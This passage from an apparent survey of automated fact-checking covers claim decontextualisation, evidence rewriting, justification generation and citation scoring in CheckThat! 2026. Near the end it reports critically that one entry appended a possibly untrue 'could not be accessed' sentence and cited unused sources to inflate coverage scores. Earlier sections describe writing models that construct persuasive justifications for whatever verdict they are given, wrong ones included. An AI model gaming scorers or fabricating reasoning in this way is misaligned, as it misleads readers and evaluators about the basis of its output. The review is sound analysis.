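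Whether missing context matters depends partly on what a search returns. "Asturias received the prize in 1967" may be clear to someone who knows Latin American literature. But a search for it might return pages about Spain's Princess of Asturias Awards, which began in 1981, and the system would find no support. The same wording would probably cause no trouble in a collection containing only biographies of Nobel laureates.

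Metropolitansky and Larson therefore propose a test that compares results after retrieval. A language model adds as much context as possible to a claim *C*, producing *C*<sub>max</sub>. The system searches for evidence on each version separately and checks whether that evidence supports it. If the evidence found for *C* supports *C*, the system also checks whether it supports *C*<sub>max</sub>. The last column of the table gives the results for Claimify, the researchers' program for extracting claims, with Google Search.

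| Does the evidence for *C* support *C*? | Does the evidence for *C*<sub>max</sub> support *C*<sub>max</sub>? | Does the evidence for *C* support *C*<sub>max</sub>? | Interpretation | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test needed | No test needed | No test needed | *C* already has all its context | 16.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The missing context made no difference | 47.6% |
| Yes | Yes | No | The verdict is the same, but the evidence for *C* may be about something else | 7.9% |
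| Yes | No | Yes | The shorter version found better evidence | 5.8% |
| Yes | No | No | The missing context changed the verdict | 6.5% |
| No | Yes | Not applicable | The missing context changed the verdict | 5.0% |
| No | No | Not applicable | The verdict is the same | 10.8% |

The 7.9% of claims with the same verdict but different evidence matter for a system that explains its verdicts. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "Miller has been described as an architect". The source was about Stephen Miller, whom people had called the architect of President Trump's immigration policies. A search might confirm the claim with a page about John Miller, who designs buildings, in which case the verdict would be right but the cited evidence would be about the wrong person.

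With Google Search, Claimify had a desirable result for 80.6% of claims. A result counted as desirable if *C* already had its context, if searching with the shorter version found better evidence, or if the context made no difference to the verdict and the evidence for *C* did not fail to support *C*<sub>max</sub>. Three other methods scored between 78.2% and 78.4%, so Claimify's advantage over them is small. The test can also reward failed searches, because when a search finds nothing useful for either version, the verdicts agree and the result counts as desirable. It records only whether the evidence supports a claim, so it treats a contradiction the same as a lack of evidence.

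### What rewriting does to retrieval and verdicts

In *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking*, Deng, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024) tested whether rewriting claims helps a search engine find evidence. Their program picks out names, pronouns and other phrases in a sentence that might be unclear, and generates a question about each. It answers the questions from the whole document, turns the answers into statements, and gives these to a model that rewrites the sentence. For example, it changed "The government does not have proper storage facilities" into a statement about the government of India. In another case, it replaced "He" with "President Obama" but left "their cause" unchanged because the document did not explain whose cause it was.

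The program changed only 21 of 149 sentences, and the search then found better evidence for 17 of those 21. Across all 149, the share of relevant results among the first three rose from 35.45% to 36.87%. The small average gain is unsurprising when most sentences stayed the same. Many claims in these data came from social media posts, which may contain only a few key points, so they may have needed less context than sentences from the middle of a long article.

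Questions can help people rewrite text too. Newman, Soldaini and colleagues (2023), in *A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents*, had some annotators write and answer questions about a passage before rewriting it. This slowed them down but produced better rewrites of scientific text. It made no difference to the quality of rewrites of Wikipedia text.

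Rewriting may not help if the system already has the right document. *MiniCheck* reports that rewriting claims with GPT-4 lowered the accuracy of its three checking models by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points. The models could often infer what a pronoun meant because the claim and the document shared context. *Enoki* (2026), which describes a program for finding errors in generated text, tests the simpler approach of replacing only pronouns. Results ranged from a loss of 0.58 points on one dataset to a gain of 3.05 on another. Replacement helped where errors depended on references between sentences, but it could introduce the wrong name where the original was already clear.

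Another option is to leave the sentence unchanged and give the model the surrounding text. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested this with claims from language models' answers to questions in Japanese. They supplied the passage that settled each claim, then added the original question and the full answer. With this addition, the share of claims that one small open model, LLM-jp-4, labelled as supported rose from 54% to 93%, even though the model was instructed to use the extra text only to work out what the claim referred to. The other three open models also performed much worse, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed comparatively little. A short rewrite may therefore be safer than the whole context for a small model, which can mistake an answer's repeated assertions for evidence.

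### Combining rewriting with splitting

Splitting a claim removes context and rewriting restores it, so each step can undo the other. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of a biography that wrongly describes Quentin Tarantino as an influential director of the 1930s. Splitting the sentence yields "He was a director", which is true if "he" refers to Tarantino. But the rewrite "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director" is false, so a system that checks it will reject the true claim that he was a director.

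Their solution is to give the checking model both the short part and the rewrite. The model judges the short part and uses the rewrite only as context. In one case, the short part stated that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career, and the rewriting model added another wrestler's real name. The checking model rejected the statement when given only the rewrite, but accepted the short part when given both versions.

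Wanner and colleagues tested several combinations of splitting and rewriting on biographies from 12 language models. When a single prompt did both, the checking model accepted 35.92% of the short parts on their own, 47.70% of the rewrites, and 51.60% of the short parts when it also had the rewrites. Splitting first and rewriting afterwards scored 46.44% when the model had both versions, while rewriting the sentence before splitting it scored 61.51%. The order of the steps can therefore make a biography appear much more or less accurate. These figures do not show which order is best, because a higher score could mean that the model accepted more true statements or more false ones. Rewriting first can also inflate the score by repeating the same easy fact in several parts.

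*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) separates a claim from its context more formally, by writing the main fact as a triple and attaching each detail as a *qualifier*. The example sentence would become (Miguel Ángel Asturias, received, Nobel Prize in Literature), with "time: 1967" as a qualifier. If the year were wrong, the checking model could mark only the qualifier as an error.

### PrimeFacts: rewriting the evidence

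Deng and colleagues, Wanner and colleagues, Gunjal and Durrett, Metropolitansky and Larson, and the *TriQua* paper rewrite claims, but *From Articles to Premises*, by Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), rewrites evidence. Their dataset, PrimeFacts, draws on 13,106 articles from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. They assumed that sentences with links to listed sources usually contain important evidence, and found 49,718 such links. They compared the original sentences with rewrites by six language models. In an example from the paper, "He took office in 2019" becomes "Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office as President of Ukraine in May 2019".

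The first test used each article's claim as a query to search the evidence from all articles for sentences from the same article. The metric was mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query a score of 1 if the first relevant sentence ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages the scores. The original sentences scored 0.43, and the rewrites scored between 0.46 and 0.59, depending on the model that wrote them.

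In the second test, each model gave verdicts using either the original sentences or the rewrites. When the verdicts were reduced to true or false, the rewrites raised macro-F1 by 4 to 7 points for every model. Llama 3.3 70B had the best results, improving from 0.68 to 0.74. On PolitiFact's five-point scale, its score improved from 0.28 to 0.35, but Llama 4 Scout's did not improve.

These gains may exaggerate the benefit of making a sentence stand alone. The rewriting model was given the claim as well as the article, so it could have copied words from the claim. The search then used the claim as its query and ranked results by matching words. A rewrite could therefore rank higher because it shared words with the claim, even if it was no clearer than the original sentence. To separate the two effects, researchers could give the rewriting model only the article. That would also be closer to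 real use, where a system stores evidence before it receives the claims to check.

Sahitaj and colleagues also measured whether each rewrite preserved the facts in the original sentence. For a rewrite *p* and an original sentence *s*, the score is:

score = *E*(*p*, *s*) × (1 − *O*(*p*, *s*))

*E* is an entailment model's estimate of the probability that the rewrite entails the original. *O* is the share of words in the rewrite that also appear in the original. Near-copies have a high *O*, which lowers their overall score. The drawback is that a good sentence that needed no changes also scores low.

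A more serious problem is that the score does not distinguish a correct addition from a wrong one. For example, the rewrite "Miguel Ángel Asturias received the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1967" has 11 words, and 5 of them match words in the original, counting a repeated word only as often as it appears there. If *E* is 0.9, an invented value, the score is about 0.49. With the same *E*, the rewrite "Hans Bethe received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1967" has 5 matches among 10 words and scores 0.45. Both rewrites imply that a man received a prize in 1967, but only the first gives the passage's meaning.

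Human annotators found no factual inconsistencies in a sample of 100 rewrites by Qwen3-235B. That is reassuring for this model and these articles, but a sample of that size could easily contain no errors even if the true error rate were 1% or 2%.

### Keeping the original beside the rewrite

Even a correct rewrite is no longer a quotation. If a justification puts it in quotation marks, readers will think the model's words appear in the source. This can also happen when a model is used to copy a sentence exactly. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that passages presented as quotations may not appear in the retrieved text.

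Sahitaj and colleagues give each rewrite an identifier that leads back to its source sentence, and advise users to compare the two. The following procedure builds on that advice and on safeguards from the other studies, though none of them tested it as a whole:

1. Use ordinary software, not a language model, to copy the original sentence. Store it with the document's title, date and address, its position in the document, and the surrounding passage.
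2. List what is unclear. For "He received the prize in 1967", the questions are who "he" was and which prize he received.
3. Answer each question from the stored document only. If it leaves more than one reasonable answer, do not rewrite the sentence. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* has the model return "Cannot be decontextualized" in such cases.
4. Put added words in brackets, as Claimify does: "[Miguel Ángel Asturias] received the [Nobel Prize in Literature] in 1967." Record which sentence supplied each addition.
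5. Check that the stored passage, including its title, entails the rewrite. This should catch the version about Hans Bethe. Then check that the rewrite entails the original sentence as understood in the passage, which should catch a rewrite that left out the year.
6. Use the rewrite to search for evidence, but give the verdict model the original sentence and its passage too, if the model can handle the extra text. If the verdict changes when the rewrite is absent, ask a person to compare the two versions.
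7. Show readers the original as the quotation and label the rewrite as an explanation of it.

The passage in the fifth step has to be long enough to include the names that the rewrite adds. If it contained only "He received the prize in 1967" and the sentence before it, it would include the prize's name but not the man's. The check would then reject a correct rewrite, and the system would have to fetch more of the article before trying again.

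## Writing the justification

After a system has found its evidence and made it readable, it has to turn that evidence into a justification. It can quote sentences from the evidence, summarise them, or explain how they lead to the verdict. The table gives an invented justification of each kind for the claim "Guatemala has won a Nobel Prize", based on the invented passage about Asturias.

| Method | Justification |
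|---|---|
| Quotation | "Miguel Ángel Asturias was a Guatemalan novelist." "He received the prize in 1967." |
| Summary | The Guatemalan novelist Miguel Ángel Asturias received the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1967. |
| Step-by-step explanation | Nobel Prizes go to people, so the claim presumably means that someone from Guatemala has won one. Miguel Ángel Asturias was Guatemalan and received the literature prize in 1967. The claim is therefore supported. |

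The quotation cannot misstate its source, but readers have to work out which prize it refers to and why a novelist matters to a claim about a country. The summary names the prize, and the step-by-step explanation also states how the system read the claim. But a model that writes its own sentences can add information that is not in the evidence. Researchers call quoting *extractive*, because it only selects existing text, and they call methods that write new text *abstractive* or *generative*.

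Developers must also choose when to write the justification. Eldifrawi and colleagues note that errors are easier to trace when separate processes produce the verdict and the justification, but the two may then contradict each other. Writing the justification for a verdict already given prevents most contradictions and lets developers use a different model for each task. Even when the justification comes first, only a causal test can establish that it influenced the verdict. Most systems write text that argues for the verdict, but the text can instead explain why the model is uncertain about it.

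### Extracting sentences from a finished fact-check

*Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) was the first study of how to generate explanations for fact-checking verdicts. It used articles from PolitiFact, which end with a short summary of the reasons for the rating. The model had to approximate this summary by choosing four sentences from the rest of the article, which averaged 39 sentences.

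The training set had 10,146 claims. For each one, a program picked the four article sentences that shared the most two-word sequences with the human summary. DistilBERT, a small language model, then learned to recognise such sentences. One version learned only this task. A joint version also learned to predict PolitiFact's six-point rating, and it shared part of its internal representation between the two tasks. Training minimised a combined error:

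*L* = 0.9 × *L*<sub>explanation</sub> + 0.1 × *L*<sub>verdict</sub>

These weights brought the two errors to roughly the same scale. The table compares the results with the human summaries.

| Measure | Human summary | Extraction only | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the human summary (ROUGE-1) | Not applicable | 35.70 | 35.13 |
| Average rank for overall quality (1 is best) | 1.58 | 2.03 | 1.90 |
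| Both annotators judged the claim correctly from the text alone | 40.3% | 23.7% | 30.0% |
| Both annotators found too little information | 6.5% | 25.0% | 18.8% |

The joint model's explanations matched the human wording slightly less well, but people ranked them higher and learned more from them. For the claim that Gwen Moore was Wisconsin's most absent member of Congress, the extraction-only model ended its explanation with the article's question about whether she was, and left out the answer. The joint model included the answer, which was that her missed votes put her at the top of the state's delegation.

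The evidence for this advantage is limited. Three annotators ranked the explanations for only 40 claims, and they often disagreed. Joint training had little effect on the verdicts, raising macro-F1 from 0.313 to 0.323.

The extracted sentences are quoted directly from the article, but the joint model predicts the rating from the whole article, so its verdict does not depend on them alone. When Atanasova and colleagues trained a verdict model on only the four sentences that best matched each human summary, it scored 0.300, compared with 0.313 for the model given the whole article. Some information useful for the verdict was therefore probably elsewhere in the article.

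*Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations* (2023) compares extractive and abstractive methods on two new datasets. Summaries were better when the model took the claim into account, and better still when a program extracted relevant sentences before a language model rewrote them. Text produced this way is still partly constrained by the source's wording but reads more naturally than quotation.

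### Writing from retrieved evidence

A system cannot summarise a fact-checking article until somebody has written one. In *JustiLM* (2024), Zeng and Gao removed this requirement by generating justifications from retrieved evidence documents. JustiLM learns from a few examples in their ExClaim dataset and, according to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, uses fact-checking articles only as extra guidance during training. It can therefore write justifications for claims that no fact-checker has covered.

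In *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2025) adapted JustiLM to write full articles, using 30 training examples. They measured accuracy with FactScore, roughly the share of a text's individual statements that a reference source supports. JustiLM scored 0.55, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 with a simple prompt and no examples. Zeng and Gao had designed JustiLM to write justifications about a paragraph long, so writing full articles was a hard test for it.

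### QRAFT: planner, writer and editor

Sahnan and colleagues began by interviewing four professional fact-checkers, who wanted an article to explain where the claim came from, what it might mean and why the evidence leads to the verdict, with sources that readers can check. One of them warned that a language model may summarise the evidence without building an argument from it.

The researchers then built QRAFT, which receives a claim, its verdict and a set of evidence documents. They did not train a new model. QRAFT instead prompts existing models to play three roles, with GPT-4o-mini as the planner and writer and GPT-4o as the editor:

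1. The planner takes notes on each document, keeping what is relevant to the claim and its verdict.
2. It makes an outline that follows the fact-checkers' preferences.
3. The writer turns the outline and notes into a draft. The planner checks the draft and may revise the outline, for up to five rounds.
4. The editor asks the writer ten questions about unclear passages and then lists the changes to make. This stage can also run up to five times.

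On 1,227 claims, QRAFT had a FactScore of 0.83, measured against the professional articles. It cited more than 90% of the evidence sources, while GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt cited about 30%. Of the web addresses QRAFT cited, 1.29% were missing from the evidence supplied, compared with 2.30% for the simple prompt. However, the simple prompt scored slightly higher on mutual entailment with the professional article, at 0.34 to QRAFT's 0.30.

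Fact-checkers also rated articles about 12 climate claims without knowing who or what had written them. The ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Article | Comprehensibility | Presentation of evidence | Fit to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt | 3.91 | 3.62 | 3.16 |
| QRAFT | 4.16 | 3.45 | 3.25 |
| Professional fact-checker | 4.66 | 4.79 | 4.83 |

With only 12 claims, the small differences between QRAFT and the simple prompt may be due to chance. Both scored far below the professionals. A language model used as a judge had rated QRAFT much higher, giving it 4.56 for its presentation of evidence on the larger test set.

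The fact-checkers found that QRAFT often reported relevant facts without connecting them to the claim. For example, one article about whether atmospheric carbon dioxide is natural gave a figure for fossil fuel emissions but did not explain what this implied about the share of the gas that comes from human activity. The fact-checkers said a complete draft would not save them much time, because they would have to check every argument, but it could give them ideas for structuring their own article.

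### Verdict anchoring

QRAFT receives the verdict before it writes anything, and its planner uses the verdict to select evidence. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, which describes an entry in an article-writing competition, calls this general method *verdict anchoring*. The entry's prompt gives Llama 3.1 8B the fact-checkers' rating, and the model writes towards that conclusion.

The method suits a newsroom in which people have already decided the verdict and want help with the writing. In a test of 200 claims, it also improved the competition entry's citation precision, from 0.051 with a plain prompt to 0.210 with an anchored one. Entailment of the professional article rose only from 0.298 to 0.311, so the model's argument was hardly any closer to the fact-checkers' reasoning. The paper suggests that citations may improve because the model can focus more on them when it doesn't have to work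 out a conclusion, but the test does not isolate this effect.

The cost is that text written to fit a given verdict cannot be assumed to show how anyone reached it. Suppose a system gives the writing model the verdict *refuted* for the Guatemala claim. The model might produce this invented justification:

> Alfred Nobel's will leaves each prize to a person, and the Nobel Foundation's statutes do not provide for a prize to a country. The 1967 literature prize went to Miguel Ángel Asturias, not to Guatemala, so the claim is refuted.

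The sources support every factual statement in this text, and many readers would find it convincing. Given the verdict *supported*, the same model could write the step-by-step explanation about Asturias, which is equally well grounded. Neither text would show how the verdict model reached its verdict. It might have output *refuted* only because the word "Guatemala" was missing from the 1967 prize page.

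A fact-checker whom Sahnan and colleagues interviewed said that, in his experience, language models invent arguments to fit their assessment of a claim, even when the evidence clearly points the other way. A wrong verdict can therefore also lead to a wrong account of the evidence.

### What TRACE shows about defending a wrong score

In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) tested how closely a writing model follows the assessment it receives. One model, trained on more than 140,000 examples, rates the reliability of a text from 0.1 to 1.0. A second model receives the text and the score and writes a justification in bullet points, without access to the first model's internal calculations.

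Chandra and colleagues changed some of the scores before passing them to the writing model, for example from 0.3 to 0.8, and left the text alone. In 89% of cases, the justification changed to suit the new score. They present this as evidence that the two models are aligned, because the writing model responds to the score instead of assessing the text independently.

This is a reasonable test of whether the justification agrees with the score. But a writing model that follows the score will usually defend a wrong one. If the first model mistakenly gives an unreliable text 0.8, the writing model receives the same input as in the experiment and will probably produce reasons to trust the text. A reader might have caught the mistake if the justification had clashed with the score, but the better the writing model follows the score, the less often they will clash.

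The percentage is hard to interpret more precisely because the paper does not report the number of cases or how the researchers judged them. The remaining 11% may include poor justifications as well as some that correctly did not support a wrong score. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the justifications are written after the scoring and do not explain the scoring model's internal workings. In their survey of 53 users, 81% reported greater confidence when they saw a justification with the score. The survey did not test whether confidence also rose when the score was wrong.

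A more informative test for a fact-checking system would give the writing model a verdict that the evidence plainly contradicts and count how often it flags the contradiction. Developers could also let the model return "the evidence does not support this verdict" and send those cases to a person.

### REFLEX: steering the explanation towards the verdict

*REFLEX* (Kong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also ties the explanation to the verdict, but it uses one model for both and works partly by changing the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Moving the activations along a direction called a *steering vector* changes what the model writes.

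REFLEX uses no retrieved evidence in its main tests. It works as follows:

1. The researchers train a language model on claims with their correct verdicts and human-written explanations.
2. They run the original and trained versions on the training claims and keep those on which exactly one version gives the correct verdict.
3. If only the trained version is correct, they attribute the improvement to better reasoning and style. If only the original is correct, they assume that training has distorted some of its knowledge. Simple classifiers find directions in the activations for each group.
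4. They choose the direction that most increases the probability of the correct verdict and use it to steer the model.
5. They compare the activations for each part of the explanation with the chosen direction. A program then removes passages that point strongly the other way, which are often redundant or noisy.

Training alone gave LLaMA-2-7B a macro-F1 of 60.59 on RAW-FC, a dataset of professionally checked claims. Steering with 465 selected examples raised this to 64.99. An earlier system, L-Defense, scored 61.20 after training on 32,240 explanations from ChatGPT. ChatGPT also rated how misleading the model's explanations were, and steering lowered the average rating from 1.90 to 1.79 (lower is better).

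The gains were much smaller with the newer Qwen-3-8B, which improved from 58.35 to 59.39. Directions learned on one dataset did not always work on another. In these transfer tests, steering raised LLaMA-2's macro-F1 by as much as 7.54 points but lowered Qwen-3's by as much as 17.31.

Kong and colleagues argue that retrieved evidence can add noise and encourage false statements. On RAW-FC, LLaMA-2 scored much higher when trained with explanations and no evidence (60.59) than with evidence and no explanations (44.85). But the order was reversed for Qwen-3, and the version trained with evidence scored 63.17, higher than the steered version without it. A stronger model may make better use of evidence, so these results do not justify leaving out evidence in general.

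Kong and colleagues call an explanation "faithful" if it is consistent with the verdict and its context, so their results do not show what the verdict depended on. Without sources, the explanations are not grounded either. The final clean-up could also hide a passage that conflicts with the verdict, and that passage may be the only visible sign that the verdict is doubtful.

### CLUE: explaining why the model is uncertain

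*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) describes CLUE, a method that explains which parts of the evidence agree or conflict and how they affect the model's confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) groups CLUE with methods that combine highlighted phrases with free text. The highlights come from measurements of the model, and the text makes them easier for people to understand.

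The system first calculates the model's uncertainty from the probabilities it gives to the three verdicts:

*u* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*)

This quantity is called *entropy*. Suppose a model gives the Guatemala claim a probability of 0.5 for *supported*, 0.4 for *refuted* and 0.1 for *not enough information*. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.10. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy would be about 0.39.

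CLUE then looks for the phrases behind the uncertainty:

1. It finds the attention head in the model's last layer that matters most to the verdict. An attention head is a component that determines how much each word draws on the others.
2. It uses the head's weights to link words in the claim with words in each piece of evidence, and words in one piece of evidence with words in another. A clustering program groups these links into pairs of phrases.
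3. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. The original model receives the three most important pairs. It gives its verdict and then explains how the agreements and conflicts affect its confidence.

A second version also steers attention while the model writes. In 100 attention heads that strongly affect uncertainty, it multiplies the weight of every word outside the chosen phrases by 0.01, then rescales the weights.

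If the evidence for the Guatemala claim consisted of Österling's speech and Nobel's will, CLUE might pair "Guatemala" with "the Guatemalan writer" as an agreement and "Guatemala has won" with "the person" as a conflict. An invented explanation based on these pairs could read:

> The speech supports the claim because it describes a laureate as Guatemalan. The will appears to conflict with the claim because it leaves the prizes to people. The verdict leans towards *supported* but is uncertain, because it depends on whether a prize to a Guatemalan counts as a prize for Guatemala.

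This is more useful than the one-sided case for *refuted*, since it identifies the question that the reader has to settle.

Sun and colleagues tested CLUE on 600 claims from each of two datasets, using three open models. To measure faithfulness, they inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the input and checked whether the explanations mentioned the words that most changed the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy. With ordinary prompting, the correlation between a word's effect and whether it was mentioned ranged from −0.130 to −0.028, so the explanations tended to mention the less influential words. CLUE raised the correlation to between 0.005 and 0.089, and attention steering raised it to between 0.020 and 0.102. The improvement was consistent, but even the highest correlation is weak.

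The human evaluation also showed little advantage for CLUE in overall quality. Twelve people ranked three explanations, two of them from CLUE, for each of 40 claims. They placed one of CLUE's first 67.8% of the time, compared with the 66.7% expected from random ranking. CLUE did somewhat better on helpfulness (73%) and avoiding redundancy (76.2%). Participants in a later study by some of the same researchers judged explanations of uncertainty more helpful than a verdict with a numerical score.

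Errors in the early steps can carry through to the final text. The researchers inspected 150 pairs of phrases and found that 35 included an incomplete phrase, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". GPT-4o mislabelled 21 of the pairs, and 13 of those appeared in the explanations. CLUE also covers only uncertainty that comes from agreement and conflict within the evidence. If a model were uncertain about the Guatemala claim because its parametric knowledge contradicted the speech, or because the search had missed Menchú, CLUE would have no pair of phrases to represent that reason.

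## Checking the justification against its sources

A justification can cite a page for a statement the page does not contain, or include a statement that no source contains. Anyone with the sources can find such errors by reading them, but this is slow, as the fact-checkers who assessed QRAFT's drafts pointed out. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the check, usually with an entailment model or a language model.

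### Four scores for a text with citations

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced citation recall and citation precision. Citation recall measures whether the sources cited for a sentence together support it. Citation precision measures whether each of those sources is needed. Evaluators can also measure evidence coverage, the share of the supplied sources that the text cites, and entailment with a human reference, which is how well the text matches a professional's article about the same claim.

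Suppose a system has four sources for the claim "Guatemala has won a Nobel Prize". They are the Nobel site's page on the 1967 literature prize, which does not mention Guatemala; an encyclopaedia entry containing only the invented sentence "Miguel Ángel Asturias was a Guatemalan novelist"; the Nobel site's page on Rigoberta Menchú; and the Nobel Foundation's statutes. The system writes this invented justification:

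| Sentence | Sources cited | Do they support it together? | Is each one needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miguel Ángel Asturias received the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1967. | Prize page | Yes | Yes |
| The 1967 literature prize therefore went to a Guatemalan. | Prize page, encyclopaedia | Yes | Yes |
| Rigoberta Menchú, a Guatemalan, received the Peace Prize in 1992. | Menchú page, encyclopaedia | Yes | No |
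| Menchú was the first Guatemalan to win a Nobel Prize. | Menchú page | No | No |
| The claim is supported, because a prize for a citizen counts as a prize for the country. | None | Not scored | Not scored |

The scores below follow the rules of a 2026 competition, as described in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026). Only sentences with citations count, and a sentence passes on precision only if it also passes on recall.

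- Citation recall is 3/4 = 0.75.
- Citation precision is 2/4 = 0.50.
- Evidence coverage is 3/4 = 0.75, because the text never cites the statutes.

*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) calculates these scores differently. Recall is a percentage of all the sentences in the text, which would give 3/5 = 0.60 here. Precision is the percentage of citations that help to support their sentence. Four of the justification's six citations do, so its precision would be 4/6 = 0.67.

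The choice of rule matters most for the false sentence about Menchú. If the system deleted only the citation from that sentence, recall under the competition's rules would rise from 0.75 to 1, because the sentence would no longer count. Recall over all sentences would stay at 0.60.

The competition's precision rule also penalises corroboration. If the system cited both a newspaper report and the Nobel site for Menchú's prize, neither source would be necessary and the sentence would fail, although a journalist would normally prefer to have two sources. The scores also leave out the last sentence, which contains the premise that the verdict depends on.

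Entailment with a reference cannot be worked out by hand, because it needs a professional's article and a model's probabilities. The competition's scorer divides both articles into chunks of three sentences and computes:

entailment = ½ × [mean over *g* of max<sub>*r*</sub> *p*(*g*, *r*) + mean over *r* of max<sub>*g*</sub> *p*(*r*, *g*)]

Here *g* is a chunk of the generated article, *r* is a chunk of the reference, and *p* is an entailment model's estimate of the probability that one entails the other. The first half tests whether the reference entails the generated article, so it falls when the article contains material that the reference lacks. The second half reverses the direction and falls when the article omits material that the reference contains.

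Errors in the judge or the citation format can make all four scores wrong. When *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* compared its automatic scores with human labels, the two agreed 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The entailment model found 82.3% of the insufficient citations, and 84.2% of those it flagged were insufficient. It was worse at spotting irrelevant citations, and about a third of those it flagged were relevant. The paper attributes this to partial support. The model treats a source that supports half of a sentence like one that supports none of it, because neither entails the whole sentence.

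Later work has tried to fix this. According to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), some researchers replace the entailment model with a large language model, and a method called ALiiCE splits each sentence into single claims and checks the citations for each one. The survey still describes human evaluation as the gold standard.

### The article-writing task at CheckThat! 2026

CheckThat!, a yearly set of fact-checking competitions, introduced a new Task 3 in 2026. Each system received a claim, the fact-checkers' verdict and the documents they had consulted, and had to write a full article in English with citations. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, point to the gap between QRAFT's articles and professional ones as a reason for the task.

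The test set had 1,158 claims, with an average of 7.8 evidence documents each. The final score was the mean of the four measures above. Struß and colleagues had also planned to have a language model compare the writing quality of the entries' articles, but this secondary rating did not count towards the ranking.

The table gives results for six systems from the leaderboard that Galat and Rizoiu (2026) reproduce in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*. The organisers' baseline gave GPT-5-mini the claim, the verdict and the first part of each document, but no examples.

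| System | Entailment | Citation precision | Citation recall | Coverage | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider (1st) | 0.278 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.563 | 0.546 |
| UTS (2nd) | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.996 | 0.484 |
| DS@GT (3rd) | 0.295 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.902 | 0.428 |
| UCPH RMT (5th) | 0.364 | 0.144 | 0.174 | 0.993 | 0.419 |
| SourceMinds (8th) | 0.245 | 0.337 | 0.339 | 0.394 | 0.329 |
| Baseline | 0.298 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.272 |

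The leaderboard lists 11 entries, while *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* reports nine teams. Some teams may have entered more than once, which could explain the difference.

Ten of the 11 entries had a higher mean score than the baseline, but only four, not including the winner, had a higher entailment score. Entailment is the only one of the four scores that compares an article's content with that of one written by a professional, so most of the progress on the leaderboard came from citing more sources or citing them more acceptably.

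### Raising coverage without using the source

DS@GT's mean was 0.156 above the baseline's, and coverage accounts for 0.143 of that. Before the language model writes anything, DS@GT's program sets aside documents that are empty or seem unrelated to the claim. It then adds the sentence "The following sources were consulted but could not be accessed" to the finished article and cites all the documents it set aside. It also appends a citation for any source that the article mentions without citing properly.

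*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* describes both additions as ways to raise the automatic scores and acknowledges that the extra sentence does not reflect real engagement with the sources. The sentence may also be untrue, because the program sets aside a non-empty document if the similarity between its opening and the claim is below 0.25. A long report that takes a while to reach the relevant material could therefore appear in the article as a source that nobody could open.

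This trick works because of how the scorer measures coverage. CheckThat! Lab's *Task 3* page describes coverage as the proportion of the evidence that is "correctly cited". But both Hasan et al. and Galat and Rizoiu describe a scorer that checks only whether a source's address appears in a citation.

In the Guatemala example, one extra sentence citing the unused statutes would raise coverage from 0.75 to 1. If the judge rejected that sentence, recall would fall to 0.60 and precision to 0.40, so the sum of the three scores would not change. With four unused sources instead of one, a sentence citing all of them would raise coverage from 0.43 to 1 and lower recall and precision by the same amounts as before, so the net gain grows with the number of unused sources.

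DS@GT's other important choice was verdict anchoring. In the test on 200 claims, it improved citation precision far more than entailment. It also raised citation recall from 0.138 to 0.304, coverage from 0.765 to 0.894 and the mean score from 0.313 to 0.430. All versions used the same document cleaning and citation repair, so the improvement came from the prompt. Changing the model that selected the evidence sentences made almost no difference.

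### Choosing sentences with the scorer's own judge

The UTS system generates almost no text of its own. It takes the article's opening sentence and conclusion from a template. Between them, it puts one sentence for each source, in the form "According to [website], [sentence copied from the source]", followed by the citation.

The competition's scorer uses a yes-or-no prompt to Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, to decide whether a source supports a sentence. Galat and Rizoiu use the same model and prompt to choose what to quote. Their program quotes the first usable sentence in a document that the model accepts, or the first usable sentence if the model rejects them all. This step and the "According to" wording together raised the mean from 0.496 to 0.524 on 3,372 validation claims.

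Galat and Rizoiu also let larger language models write the text. In a test on 29 claims, full drafts by an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.026 below the plain template. In another test, on 50 claims, drafts by a 30-billion-parameter model scored 0.070 below the finished system. The samples are small, and many of the losses came from citations in the wrong format, so these results do not show that the drafts were worse to read. Galat and Rizoiu say their templates do not produce the prose that fact-checking journalism needs.

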